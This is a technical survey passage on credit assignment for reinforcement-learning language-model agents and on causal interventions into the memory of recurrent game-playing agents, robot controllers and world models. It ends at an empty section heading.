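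credit(t) = actual return − estimated return with step t replaced by a default

An action's score depends on the default it is compared with. Averaged over possible continuations, a wrong approval scores 0.40 − 0.88 = −0.48 against a fresh decision by the same agent, but 0.40 − 1 = −0.60 against a guaranteed refusal. Zhang proves that the average difference between two branches is an unbiased estimate of the chosen comparison if both branches start from the same restored state and continue under the same rules. Many language-model methods don't run the second branch and instead use a model to predict its outcome. Zhang classes those scores as relative to the model until someone checks them against real branches.

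### One score for a whole run

Training a critic as large as the agent itself is expensive and often unstable. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) avoids it by running the same task several times and scoring each run against the group:

A(i) = (R(i) − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Suppose the refund agent makes eight attempts and seven succeed. Each success scores +0.38 and the failure scores −2.65. Every token the agent wrote in a run gets that run's score, so in the failed run the greeting gets the same −2.65 as the wrong approval.

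If all eight runs open with the same greeting, the contributions cancel (seven times 0.38 against one −2.65, apart from rounding). GRPO is therefore noisy about the greeting but not systematically wrong. When the greetings differ, training discourages the wording used in the failed run until enough other runs balance it out. If all eight runs succeed, which happens in 36% of groups with this agent, every score is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

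Another problem, according to Tan and colleagues, is that the group mean estimates the value at the start of the task, which makes it a poor standard for judging a decision made when the run is already nearly won or lost. Zhang also cites experiments in which agents trained on run-level feedback began repeating the same safe actions, but does not claim that this happens in long runs generally.

### Finer credit within a run

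The most direct refinement is to measure the value of an intermediate state by continuing from it. VinePPO, which Zhang describes, stops at a point in a chain of reasoning, samples K continuations, and uses their average reward in place of a critic's prediction. With K = 10 and a true success rate of 0.4, the standard error is 0.15, so detecting small effects requires a large K. The compute required grows with both K and the number of points. For an agent with tools, someone must also restore the files, web pages and databases, because feeding the old text back to the model doesn't restore them.

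GiGPO uses branches that already exist in the collected runs, so it needs no extra ones. It first compares whole runs, as GRPO does, then finds steps in different runs that started from the same state and compares what followed. For instance, if several attempts reach the same open order, those that approve a refund can be compared with those that refuse it. The method works only where states recur, and the agent's memory may contain different histories in two runs that show the same page.

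HCAPO, a method by Tan and colleagues, adapts the hindsight ratio to language models. After a run ends, the researchers add a successful outcome to the prompt and use the same model to compute each action's probability given that outcome. This takes one pass through existing text and accounted for about 8.3% of training time. They then divide each probability by the run's average, limit extreme values, and multiply the discounted reward by the result. They normalise this product and use it to correct the GRPO score, setting negative corrections in successful runs to zero.

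The original formula compares an action's probability with and without knowledge of the outcome. HCAPO instead divides by the run's average, which compares the action's probability with those of other actions in the run and can favour routine steps. Suppose a greeting has probability 0.95 either way, a lookup has 0.70 either way, and a key decision rises from 0.20 to 0.60 when the model is given the outcome. The original ratios are 1, 1 and 3. HCAPO's ratios, before any limits are applied, are 1.27, 0.93 and 0.80, so the key decision gets the lowest. Also, if failed runs earn a reward of zero, the product of ratio and reward is zero for each of their steps, so the ratio cannot distinguish the mistake from the other steps.

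Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, estimate progress after every tool call in search tasks with a known answer. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the run so far and computes the average log-probability ℓ of the correct answer's tokens. The remaining gap is d = −ℓ + 0.1, and the credit for a turn is

credit = log(d before the turn / d after the turn)

Halving d gives a credit of 0.69, and a redundant search gives about zero. Increasing ℓ from −0.2 to −0.1 gives 0.41, while the same increase from −5.1 to −5.0 gives only 0.02. As with RUDDER, the sum of the one-step credits depends only on the start and end of the run, so the agent cannot increase its total by adding unnecessary steps.

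A search often returns only a list of links, and the answer becomes more likely when the agent opens one of them. Tao and colleagues therefore average the credit over the current turn and the next two, giving later turns less weight, and add the result to the GRPO score. The length of this look-ahead is a choice of outcome horizon. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard research questions about a fixed collection of documents, accuracy was 30.0% with no turn credit, 35.6% with the best look-ahead and 28.9% with the longest. Each ablation was a single training run, but the results suggest that extending the look-ahead soon credits a turn for unrelated events.

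In Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), *Self-Credit*, the agent itself nominates the important turns. When its history grows too long, it replaces the history with a summary that cites the turns holding critical evidence. The training algorithm then matches similar turns across runs of the same task, for example searches that found mostly the same documents, and adjusts their weights:

- A turn cited in at least two successful runs and no failed run gets extra positive credit.
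- A turn cited in at least two failed runs and no successful run gets a stronger penalty.
- A turn cited in both kinds of run gets no extra weight.

Other cited turns in successful runs get a smaller boost, and uncited turns keep the ordinary GRPO score. The comparison with other runs guards against an agent that cites everything.

*Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes EFCA, the simplest of these methods. EFCA searches the environment's replies for set phrases. "Nothing happens" scores −1 and a reply beginning "You open" scores +1, with a further penalty after several turns without progress. The algorithm multiplies the step's discounted return by a weight set by the total. Opening an irrelevant drawer therefore counts as progress, so EFCA is closer to rewarding generally useful behaviour than to tracing an outcome back to its causes.

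### Reported gains

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop is a simulated online shop. Yin and colleagues trained on questions from BrowseComp-Plus itself and tested on 83 others. Tao and colleagues trained on synthetic questions, so the two groups' rows are not comparable with each other.

| Method and benchmark | Model | GRPO | GiGPO | New method |
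|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO, ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| HCAPO, WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.1 | 72.8 | 73.8 |
| TRACE, BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3-4B | 30.0 | 27.7 | 35.6 |
| TRACE, BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36.4 | 33.0 | 42.6 |
| Self-Credit, BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3-8B | 27.7 | 26.1 | 40.6 |
| Self-Credit, BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3-32B | 33.3 | 38.2 | 47.0 |

Every new method beats GRPO in its own paper. HCAPO's lead over GiGPO is at most one point, which is less than the variation between its training runs. GiGPO scores far above GRPO on ALFWorld but below it in three of the four comparisons on BrowseComp-Plus. A plausible reason is that the same state recurs often in a small simulated house and rarely in a long search, although none of these papers tests this directly.

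The baselines are also less reliable than they appear in the table. Tan and colleagues took their GRPO figures from earlier papers. Huo and colleagues took theirs from a different paper, in which GRPO with the same model scores 83.3 on ALFWorld and 75.0 on WebShop. That WebShop score is higher than HCAPO's 73.8, so whether HCAPO improves on GRPO in WebShop depends on which baseline one uses.

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, of which 56 propose methods for assigning credit and 13 do closely related work. Zhang audits 42 of the 56 in detail, but these 42 are not a random sample. Of the 42, 40 compare their method with run-level credit and 39 test the effect of removing the credit component. Only 19 fully match the model, data and budget between the method and its baseline. Ten repeat the training to measure how much results vary, and 21 report no measure of uncertainty.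 Zhang declines to rank the methods on this evidence, which seems right given the two WebShop baselines.

### Does better training mean correct credit?

Even a large, repeatable gain wouldn't show that a method had found the actions responsible, because training can also improve when updates become less noisy. Suppose an agent chooses between A and B with equal probability and earns 11 for A and 10 for B. In a standard policy update, the push towards A is half the reward after choosing A and minus half the reward after choosing B, so it is either 5.5 or −5. The average push is 0.25, which correctly favours A but is small compared with the variation between updates. If training first subtracts the average reward of 10.5, the push is 0.25 every time. In a longer run, subtracting the same constant at every step would also help, but it wouldn't show which step mattered.

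Reward shaping can also help. It gives every state a score and adds each change in score to the agent's reward. Under standard assumptions, the best policy stays the same whichever scores are chosen. Well-chosen scores speed up learning by encouraging useful habits, such as opening documents, even in runs where those documents made no difference. TRACE's one-step credit has this form, but the guarantee does not carry over exactly because TRACE also looks ahead and uses the score changes directly as credit. Its score measures how predictable the answer is to a frozen model given the text, so an agent can get credit for opening the right document and then ignore what it read.

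Zhang's survey also describes CARL, which updates the agent only at decisions where it was uncertain. CARL matched full training with 72% fewer gradient updates. The agent's uncertainty was useful for choosing where to train, but as Zhang points out, it does not measure causal contribution.

In the most informative test in these papers, Yin and colleagues replaced the agent's citations with random ones and left the rest of Self-Credit unchanged.

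| Version | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, same credit for every turn | 32.1 | 36.9 |
| Random citations | 32.5 | 38.6 |
| All turns eligible for reweighting | 27.7 | 42.2 |
| The agent's own citations | 40.6 | 47.0 |

Nearly all of the gain over uniform credit disappears when the citations are random. This is good evidence that the choice of turns matters and that lower noise or stronger updates are not the whole explanation. With the larger model, though, about half of the gain remains when every turn is eligible, so the comparison between runs accounts for part of it. EFCA's ablation on the smaller Qwen2.5 model is harder to interpret. The full method scored 95.3 on ALFWorld, compared with 92.0 without reweighting, but removing either of its two signals lowered the score to about 91, slightly worse than no reweighting.

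A method can choose useful turns without measuring their effects. Yin and colleagues also checked the citations against turns that found relevant documents and turns that a stronger model judged important. This shows that the citations are sensible, but a relevant document may not have changed the answer. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) similarly warn in *The Horizon Gap* that the step-level signals used in training and evaluation may share assumptions about what counts as progress, in which case agreement between them proves little.

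Logs alone sometimes can't determine even the direction of an effect, as Zhang shows with a small example. Suppose a support agent sends a refund when some hidden fact is true and a replacement when it is false, each half the time, and every customer ends up satisfied. In one possible world, a refund always works but a replacement fails whenever the hidden fact is true, so always sending refunds would satisfy every customer and always sending replacements would satisfy only half. In another, a replacement always works but a refund fails whenever the fact is false, so replacements are better by the same amount. Both worlds produce the same log. The same problem affects any method that compares runs with matching visible histories when something relevant but hidden differs between them.

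One could check the credits directly by restoring a run just before a credited step, trying alternative actions, and comparing the measured differences in outcome with the credits. Zhang proposes a benchmark of this kind, with decision points built into the tasks and repeated branches to measure how much identical restarts differ by chance.

### The action and the state behind it

A method that passed that test perfectly would give the correct credit to the mistaken approval at step 2, but it would not explain why the agent approved the refund. One agent may approve it because it read the old staff note, and another because training left it with a habit of refunding every late parcel. If both make the mistake equally often and the later steps are the same, the advantage is −0.48 in both cases. Training lowers the probability of the approval either way, so the reason may not matter much for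 that purpose.

The difference matters to someone trying to repair the agent, because deleting the note would help only the first one. Self-Credit comes closest to addressing this, since a citation names the turn that supposedly held the evidence. But the citation is the agent's own report, and the method uses it to reweight that turn's tokens without testing whether the information there caused the later choice.

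## Interventions on the memory of recurrent game-playing agents

Several groups have edited the memory of a small network that plays Sokoban to test whether stored information causes its later choices. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable, and playing well requires working out the later pushes before making the early ones.

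The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is an LSTM with a memory in the shape of the board. Each of its three layers stores a list of numbers for every square and updates the list using the square and its neighbours. The network runs all three layers three times before each move, in passes called ticks. It learns from reward alone and has no separate model of the game for trying out moves, so if it plans ahead, the plan must be somewhere in these numbers.

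### Reading and rewriting a route

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to look for plans. They let the agent play thousands of levels to the end, then labelled every square at every step with what happened there later. One label recorded the direction in which the agent next pushed a box off the square, and another recorded the direction from which the agent next stepped onto it. Either label was "never" if the event didn't happen again. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from just the 32 numbers stored at that square. It did far better than a probe given only the board, and including the neighbouring squares barely helped. When drawn on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

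A linear probe has one vector for each possible answer, which also makes it an editing tool. To write answer k onto a square, the researchers added the probe's vector for k to the memory there:

new memory at the square = old memory at the square + w(k)

They designed 25 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and 25 in which it could push a box along either kind of route. Rotating and reflecting these gave 200 levels of each type. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers wrote "never" onto squares along the short route and a direction onto the start of the long one, and counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they repeated the edits with vectors of similar size from randomly initialised probes. The table shows the success rates in per cent.

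| Layer edited | Agent route | Agent route, random probe | Box route | Box route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The trained vectors clearly work better, but the random ones divert the agent surprisingly often. Their success rates on agent routes averaged 28 to 34%, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 points across five probes, so at least one random probe at each layer must have succeeded in more than half of the levels. The box result at layer 3 is therefore the clearest evidence, because the trained vectors succeeded 80.6% of the time and the random ones almost never did.

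The researchers also repeated the "never" edit at every step of the run, but repeated the direction edit only until the agent had stepped onto the square or pushed the box off it. Repetition makes a large difference even in the one-number memory with a = 0.9. Adding 1 at each of ten steps leaves the memory 6.5 higher just after the tenth, while adding 1 only at the first step leaves it 0.39 higher at that point. The experiment therefore shows that the agent follows a plan that someone keeps rewriting, but not that one change at the start would have sent it the long way.

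### Predicting 50 steps ahead, changing the next move

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and tested it on difficult levels from a standard collection. Their box probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance, in levels limited to 120 steps.

They also used a more careful edit. Adding a fixed vector changes the memory by the same amount whether or not it already holds the wanted direction. They instead made the smallest change that raised the probe's score for that direction to a chosen level α:

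h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖²

Here h is the memory at the square and p is the probe's vector. They set the scores of the other directions to zero. If α was too low, the edit did nothing, and if α was too high, the agent began to move at random.

| Probe | Prediction (F1, out of 100) | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
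| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |

F1 measures accuracy, counting both missed and false predictions. The average is the share of edits after which the agent moved as the edited memory specified. Many box edits failed because the new direction would have left the box stuck, for example against a wall, and the agent usually didn't make such pushes. The researchers therefore added the best case, which counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works.

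The average is a better guide than the best case to how reliably an edit controls the agent, because the best case may mostly reflect having three attempts. If each attempt worked independently 49.3% of the time, at least one of the three would work 87% of the time. The same calculation for the agent probe gives 20%. Both figures are close to the reported best-case rates.

The edits also tested a much shorter horizon than the predictions. The researchers changed the memory at the box's or agent's current square, so they were testing its next move. Even if a probe predicts a push 50 steps ahead and an edit changes the next push, this doesn't show that the stored plan for step 50 causes the push at step 50, because the network may rebuild that part of the plan many times in between.

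### Plans improve with time

There is good evidence that the network keeps revising its plan. In one level, Bush and colleagues' probe showed that the network initially planned to push a box into a corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box. Over the next few ticks, the network replaced this route with a longer one. In other levels, it first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then changed the plan to send one of them elsewhere.

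Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The probes predicted its later behaviour more accurately over those ticks. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that six extra steps of thinking time raised the success rate by 4.7%. Without the extra time, the agent failed some levels that it could solve with it, and in those levels it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

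The agent also gains time to plan by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every move reduces its reward. Its plan was worse than usual when a circle began (an F1 of 51, compared with 68 at similar times in other runs) and improved faster during the circle. Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the walking itself mattered by making the agent stand still for the same number of steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed its original path for 30 steps or more.

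Whether deleting one of these circles changes the outcome can depend on the choice between replay and re-execution. A circle leaves the board unchanged, so deleting it and replaying the remaining recorded moves gives the same result. Under re-execution, the network would have less time to compute before its first push and might choose a different one.

The timing of an intervention matters for the same reason. Taufeeque and colleagues excluded the first five steps of each level from their probe data because the plan was still forming. The same edit interferes with an unfinished plan at step 1 but has to displace a finished one at step 10.

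### How the network builds a plan

Bush and colleagues interpret the revisions as a search in which the network evaluates its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) were less sure, because they found no stored value for each competing plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later gave a more detailed account based on the network's weights.

They found that they didn't need probes to read the plan. The network has 96 channels, each storing one number per square, and 59 of them hold parts of the plan. A high value in a "box right" channel at some square means that a box there will go right. The network builds a route in four stages:

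- It marks squares next to boxes and targets.
- At each update, its weights extend these marks by one square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until the two ends meet.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights carry back along the path. This erases the dead end and lets another route grow.
- Where two directions compete at one square, each weakens the other until only the stronger remains.

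Some channels hold longer-term plans. If two boxes have to pass through the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the later push until the earlier one is over.

The researchers tested several of these stages by intervening. In a level with two equally good routes, they removed the weights through which "down" and "right" compete, and both routes stayed active. They also made the negative values next to a path positive. This kept the path from being erased in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but only 48.9% in the short-term channels, where negative values also have other uses.

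They then tested whether the network needs its stored plan. At each step they set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute the channel from the current board and the other channels. This removes what the channel had stored over several moves but keeps its activity close to normal. Doing this to all 59 plan channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing it to a random 37 of them lowered it by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 channels outside the plan.

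Knowing the channels also helps explain the poor 2024 result for agent directions. Editing the agent channels directly worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe on the same best-case measure. For boxes, the success rate rose only from 82.5% to 86.3%. The 2025 paper argues that the probes had put weight on channels that merely correlate with the agent's moves. The success rate for direct edits to the agent channels is still fairly low because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves that push one.

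The highest score, 99.7%, came from editing the channels that hold the next action just before the network outputs it. This result is the least informative for attribution because an edit so close to the output will work regardless of what led to the decision.

### After the editing stops

In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues could keep the agent on a poor plan by continuously editing its memory. When they stopped, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. They tentatively suggest this happened because they had edited the memory only at the current square of the box, target or agent, while the rest still held contradictory information.

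The circuit account makes this plausible. Neighbouring squares feed values into the edited square at every tick, and the network receives the board as input again at every move, so it keeps building new routes from the same boxes and targets. It updates its memory 30 times in ten moves, and a small edit at the start has to persist through all of these updates. Researchers have measured how single edits decay in learned world models, which are networks that predict what an environment will do next.

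The edited memory may influence routes even if a single early edit leaves the final route unchanged, because the edit may have changed the plan for a move or two before the network repaired it. But if the edit lasts just long enough for the agent to push a box into a corner, the Sokoban level is lost for good, even if no trace of the edit remains in the memory.

A single early edit can also last if it contains enough of a plan. In a 2025 case study, Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the network's memory at the start of a level. The box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7, and they wrote both routes into the memory, leaving out the last two squares of each. The network completed both routes, then kept the longer one and erased the other. When they left out three squares of the long route and two of the short one, the network chose the short one. This is only one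 level, but it suggests that a nearly complete plan can last without further editing if it is in place before any rival has formed.

### Clearing and freezing a robot's memory

In *MemJev*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) altered the recurrent memory of a system that controls a simulated robot. A model that takes images and text chooses the next subgoal, such as which cup to lift, and a separate policy moves the arm. The policy receives only current input, and the model directly receives only the last eight camera frames, or 6.4 seconds. Older information can affect the choice of subgoal only through the recurrent memory, which has a fixed size.

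The researchers changed this memory during 800 test runs without changing the network's weights. They tried clearing it before every decision and rebuilding it from the last eight frames, freezing it so that it held only the instruction and any demonstration video, and swapping it for the memory from another run of the same task. They also trained a separate version without the memory. The table shows the percentage of successful runs, with tasks grouped by what the robot has to remember.

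| Condition | All tasks | Repetitions so far | Hidden objects | Earlier events | Demonstrated movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal memory | 57.3 | 67.0 | 49.5 | 65.3 | 47.5 |
| Cleared | 26.8 | 16.0 | 39.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| Frozen | 39.5 | 13.0 | 42.0 | 57.0 | 46.0 |
| Swapped | 36.6 | 42.0 | 45.0 | 28.0 | 31.5 |
| Trained without memory | 38.2 | 41.5 | 38.5 | 38.0 | 35.0 |

Freezing the memory severely hurt performance on the counting tasks, where the robot has to keep track of its own repetitions, but hardly affected the copying tasks, where it has to reproduce demonstrated movements. When the researchers instead kept the demonstration out of the memory, the pattern reversed, with 68.5% success on the counting tasks and 10.5% on the copying tasks. They evaluated each intervention in a single run, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise.

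The effect of freezing the memory also took time to appear. Park and colleagues measured how often the model chose the correct subgoal in the nine tasks that begin with a demonstration video. With frozen memory, it did as well as the normal system for the first 12 seconds after the video, then fell behind. Between 51 and 65 seconds, it was correct in 50.6% of decisions, compared with 70.6% for the normal system and 30.6% with cleared memory. A ten-second experiment would have shown no effect of writing new frames into the memory. The effect was probably delayed because early decisions depend mostly on the demonstration, while later ones also depend on what the robot has done since, some of which is no longer in the last eight frames.

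The researchers applied these interventions throughout the run, as with the "never" edits in Sokoban. The 12 seconds are how long missing updates took to matter. The effect of clearing the memory once may last for quite a different length of time.

### Memory states that never occur naturally

Clearing the memory lowered success by about 30 percentage points, but the version trained without memory was only 19 points below the normal system. The version without memory may have learned other ways to do the tasks. Clearing the memory may also mislead the system, because a memory rebuilt from eight frames resembles one from the start of a run. In the middle of a task, it may wrongly indicate that the robot has done nothing yet. This would fit the results on the counting tasks, where success was 16.0% with cleared memory and 41.5% for the version trained without it.

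The same objection applies to most edits of a network's internal activity. If an edit creates a state that the network never reaches by itself, the resulting behaviour may reveal little about how the network normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily edits can create such states in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. For example, if the natural states are pairs of numbers on or inside a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first number of one with the second number of the other can give (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They also tested three common editing methods on real networks, including adding the average difference between two groups, and all three produced states that differed from natural ones.

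The unnatural part of the change is harmless if the rest of the network does not respond to it, because it then does not affect the output. But Grant and colleagues also construct a small network in which it causes trouble. The network assigns inputs to class A or B, and adding the average difference between the classes to a B input changes the answer to A, as intended. In one case, however, the change works entirely through a unit that is silent for every natural input. A researcher would conclude that they had found the network's mechanism for recognising A, when the edit had activated a pathway that the network never uses for natural inputs.

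An unnatural edit can also have an effect that appears only in some contexts. With the same edit, an extended version of the network gives answer A while a context value is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1, it gives a third answer, C, which it would not naturally give at those values. Such effects seem especially relevant to long runs, because every later step supplies a new context. An edit that looks harmless at step 5 could change the action at step 40 for reasons unrelated to the agent's normal memory.

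The Sokoban experiments are only partly protected against this. The random vectors of Bush and colleagues show what a disturbance of similar size does, but a trained vector could still work through a pathway the network does not normally use. Recomputing a channel after erasing its stored value is safer, because the network itself produces the new value.

Grant and colleagues propose a remedy for methods that learn which directions in a network's activity carry a variable, then swap those directions between runs. During this learning, they add a penalty when the edited state is far from the average of natural states with the same values of the variables:

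penalty = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

Here ĥ is the edited state, h* is the average of the natural states, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on the penalty made the edits more natural, and they worked just as well. In a synthetic task, a modified version of the penalty reduced the distance between edited and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions it found worked better on classes left out of training.

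The penalty makes unnatural pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out, and Grant and colleagues have no general test for whether a divergence is harmful. They also didn't try the penalty on a recurrent agent, where it would be harder to apply. The average of several good Sokoban plans may not be a plan, so the target could be unnatural. The comparison states would also have to match the current board. In MemJev, the swapped memories all came from real runs, but success in the tasks about earlier events still fell from 65.3% to 28.0% because each memory came from a different run than the one it was put into.

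## Following one internal edit after the editing stops

The Sokoban agent usually returned to a plan of its own when researchers stopped editing its memory. Because they had edited the memory repeatedly, this does not show how long the effect of one edit lasts. Measuring that requires editing the memory once and comparing the run with an otherwise identical run without the edit.

World models are well suited to this test. A world model might predict the next frame of a video game from the recent past and an action. It then uses that prediction as input for the next one, so it can continue for many steps without seeing the real game. Both errors and corrections carry over from one prediction to the next.

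Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RolloutFaith*, measured how long corrections last in three world models:

- DIAMOND generates each frame from the previous four and has no other memory.
- DreamerV3 has a recurrent memory and a sampled state that describes the current frame.
- STORM is a transformer. It also samples a description of each frame, and it keeps a cache computed from earlier ones.

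The three tasks were Crafter (a survival game on a grid), Cartpole (a moving cart that balances a pole) and CoinRun (a platform game). A score from 0 to 100 measures how well a predicted frame matches the real one. It compares tiles in Crafter, the outline of the cart and pole in Cartpole, and terrain in CoinRun, so scores on different tasks are not comparable.

### One edit, then eight unedited steps

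Each test starts from real frames. The model makes four predictions by itself, the researchers edit its internal activity once during the fifth, and the model then makes eight more without editing. A paired run leaves out the edit but uses the same actions and random numbers, so any difference between the two runs comes from the edit. The researchers did this at 229 points in 133 episodes or levels, with three sets of random numbers at each point.

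If q(h) is the score h steps after the edit, the two measures are

immediate gain = q(0) with the edit − q(0) without it

sustained gain = average of [q(h) with the edit − q(h) without it] for h = 1 to 8

The main edit is activation patching, which replaces activity at one location in the model with activity that the same model computes from real observations. This reference patch shows how much a correction at that location can achieve, but it doesn't provide a way to find the correction without the reference activity.

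Here is one example from STORM on a CoinRun level:

| | Without the edit | With the edit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the edit | 72.2 | 96.4 | 24.2 |
| Eight steps later | 61.3 | 70.0 | 8.7 |

Over the eight steps, the edited run loses 26.4 points and the unedited run loses 10.9, so 36% of the original gain remains. Without the unedited run for comparison, the edit might seem to have left no benefit, because the edited run's final score of 70.0 is below the unedited model's starting score of 72.2. Yao and colleagues picked this example because it shows a clear repair followed by a decline. Averaged over all the CoinRun levels, STORM's gain fell from 6.17 points at the edit to 2.65 eight steps later.

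### Where the gain grew

The table shows the average gains from the reference patch, in points.

| Model and task | At the edit | Average over steps 1 to 8 | At step 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | 15.23 | 10.76 | 8.02 |
| DIAMOND, Cartpole | 5.97 | 9.01 | 12.71 |
| DIAMOND, CoinRun | 7.62 | 4.14 | 1.47 |
| DreamerV3, Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.74 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
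| DreamerV3, CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| STORM, Crafter | 8.32 | 3.62 | 1.97 |
| STORM, Cartpole | 12.05 | 8.90 | 8.09 |
| STORM, CoinRun | 6.17 | 3.35 | 2.65 |

The sustained gain is positive in all nine cases. In five of them (all three models on Crafter, plus DIAMOND and STORM on CoinRun), it shrinks as the averaging window gets longer. But the gain more than doubles by step 8 for DIAMOND on Cartpole, and it increases by a smaller amount for DreamerV3 on Cartpole and CoinRun.

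A gain can grow even while the edited run gets worse, if the unedited run gets worse faster. This seems a plausible explanation for Cartpole, where a small error in the pole's angle can lead to much larger errors later.

As in the one-number memory, each step can shrink or enlarge the change an edit makes. In a world model, this also depends on the actions that follow, so the same kind of edit can last longer in some situations than in others. For STORM on Crafter, the sustained gain was 2.24 points when the later actions varied little and 4.81 when they varied more.

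The paired runs share their actions, so the experiment doesn't measure any effect an edit could have by changing what an agent does. An agent that planned with the corrected predictions might choose different actions, and its run could then diverge much further from the original. The sustained gain measures how long a correction lasts inside the model, not its total effect on such an agent.

### Editors that have to find the correction

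Yao and colleagues also tested ten methods that learn to correct the model's activity. These methods can use the current real frame but not the reference activity. The reference patch had a higher sustained gain than the best learned method in eight of the nine cases. Most of the learned edits had small effects, many of them statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The learned corrections also transferred poorly. The sustained gain was lower on test data than on validation data in 68 of the 90 combinations of editor, model and task, and in 25 of those, the correction helped on validation data but did harm on test data. The editors had only 15 to 36 training examples per task, so a larger dataset might give better results.

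An edit can fail because it points in the wrong direction or because it is too small. To separate these causes, the researchers rescaled the reference correction to the size of the learned edit. With STORM on Cartpole, an editor called LoReFT gained 0.59 points, while the reference correction at the same size gained 10.02, so the problem was the direction. With DIAMOND on Crafter, LoReFT gained 0.18 and the reference correction gained only 0.48 at the same size, compared with 10.76 at full size, so most of the problem was that the edit was too small.

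LoReFT normally learns to improve only the frame it edits. Yao and colleagues therefore trained a delayed version that runs the unchanged world model for four more steps and learns to reduce errors in those later frames. With DIAMOND on Cartpole, this raised the sustained gain from 0.32 to 3.24 points.

Elsewhere the results were mixed. The delayed version beat ordinary LoReFT in three of the nine cases at the edited frame, five over the next eight steps, and six over steps 17 to 24. In two of those six, it only removed or reduced a harmful effect. With DIAMOND on CoinRun, the delayed version made the edited frame 8.67 points worse and the next eight frames 1.17 points worse on average. Training on later consequences looks promising, but it does not yet produce reliable corrections.

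The gain on Cartpole may not come from repairing a particular error either. The researchers asked the editor to make no change by giving it a description of the frame the model had already predicted, and the sustained gain was still 3.24 points. With DreamerV3 on Cartpole, the one case where ordinary LoReFT beat the reference patch, ordinary LoReFT gained 3.22 points with either request, while the reference patch gained 0.92. These editors probably learned to correct a recurring model error, whatever the current frame shows. A lasting improvement alone therefore doesn't show that an editor found the state responsible for a specific mistake.

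### Component restoration

Knowing that an effect lasts does not reveal which part of the state carries it. Component restoration tests this by undoing part of the change:

- Make the edit and let the model continue to the next step.
- Reset one part of its state to the value from the unedited run, and leave the rest as it is.
- Let the model continue to step 24, and measure how much of the gain remains over steps 9 to 24.

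If the gain disappears, the later effect depended on the part the researchers reset. When they reset every part, the rest of the run matched the unedited run exactly, as it should.

The table gives the results for Cartpole. The "current output" is the newest frame in DIAMOND and the sampled state in DreamerV3 and STORM. The "older memory" is the three preceding frames in DIAMOND, the recurrent memory in DreamerV3 and the cache in STORM.

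| Model and edit | Gain with nothing reset | After resetting the current output | After resetting the older memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, reference patch | 12.88 | −1.20 | 11.97 |
| DreamerV3, reference patch | 1.22 | 1.09 | 0.12 |
| DreamerV3, delayed LoReFT | 4.95 | 4.77 | 0.28 |
| STORM, reference patch | 5.54 | 2.44 | 2.74 |

In DIAMOND, the newest frame carries almost all of the effect forward. By the time of the reset, the edited frame is presumably one of the three older ones, since otherwise resetting those would change nothing. The correction has by then passed into the next frame, and the edited frame has little further influence.

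In DreamerV3, the edit changes only the sampled state, but one step later nearly all of the lasting effect is in the recurrent memory. In STORM, the effect persists through both the sampled state and the memory. Resetting either one removes about half of the gain, and the two losses add up to 5.90 points, close to the total gain of 5.54.

A partial reset combines values from two runs, which may create an unnatural internal state. To check, Yao and colleagues repeated the resets after random edits of the same size and subtracted the resulting losses from the original ones. For delayed LoReFT in DreamerV3, 4.62 of the 4.68 points lost by resetting the memory remained, as did both of STORM's losses on Cartpole. However, they had these controls for only three of the nine combinations of model and task, and only five of the twelve comparisons clearly differed from zero. They had none for DIAMOND,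 although its design guarantees that some combination of frames carries the effect.

### Steering a language model for one token

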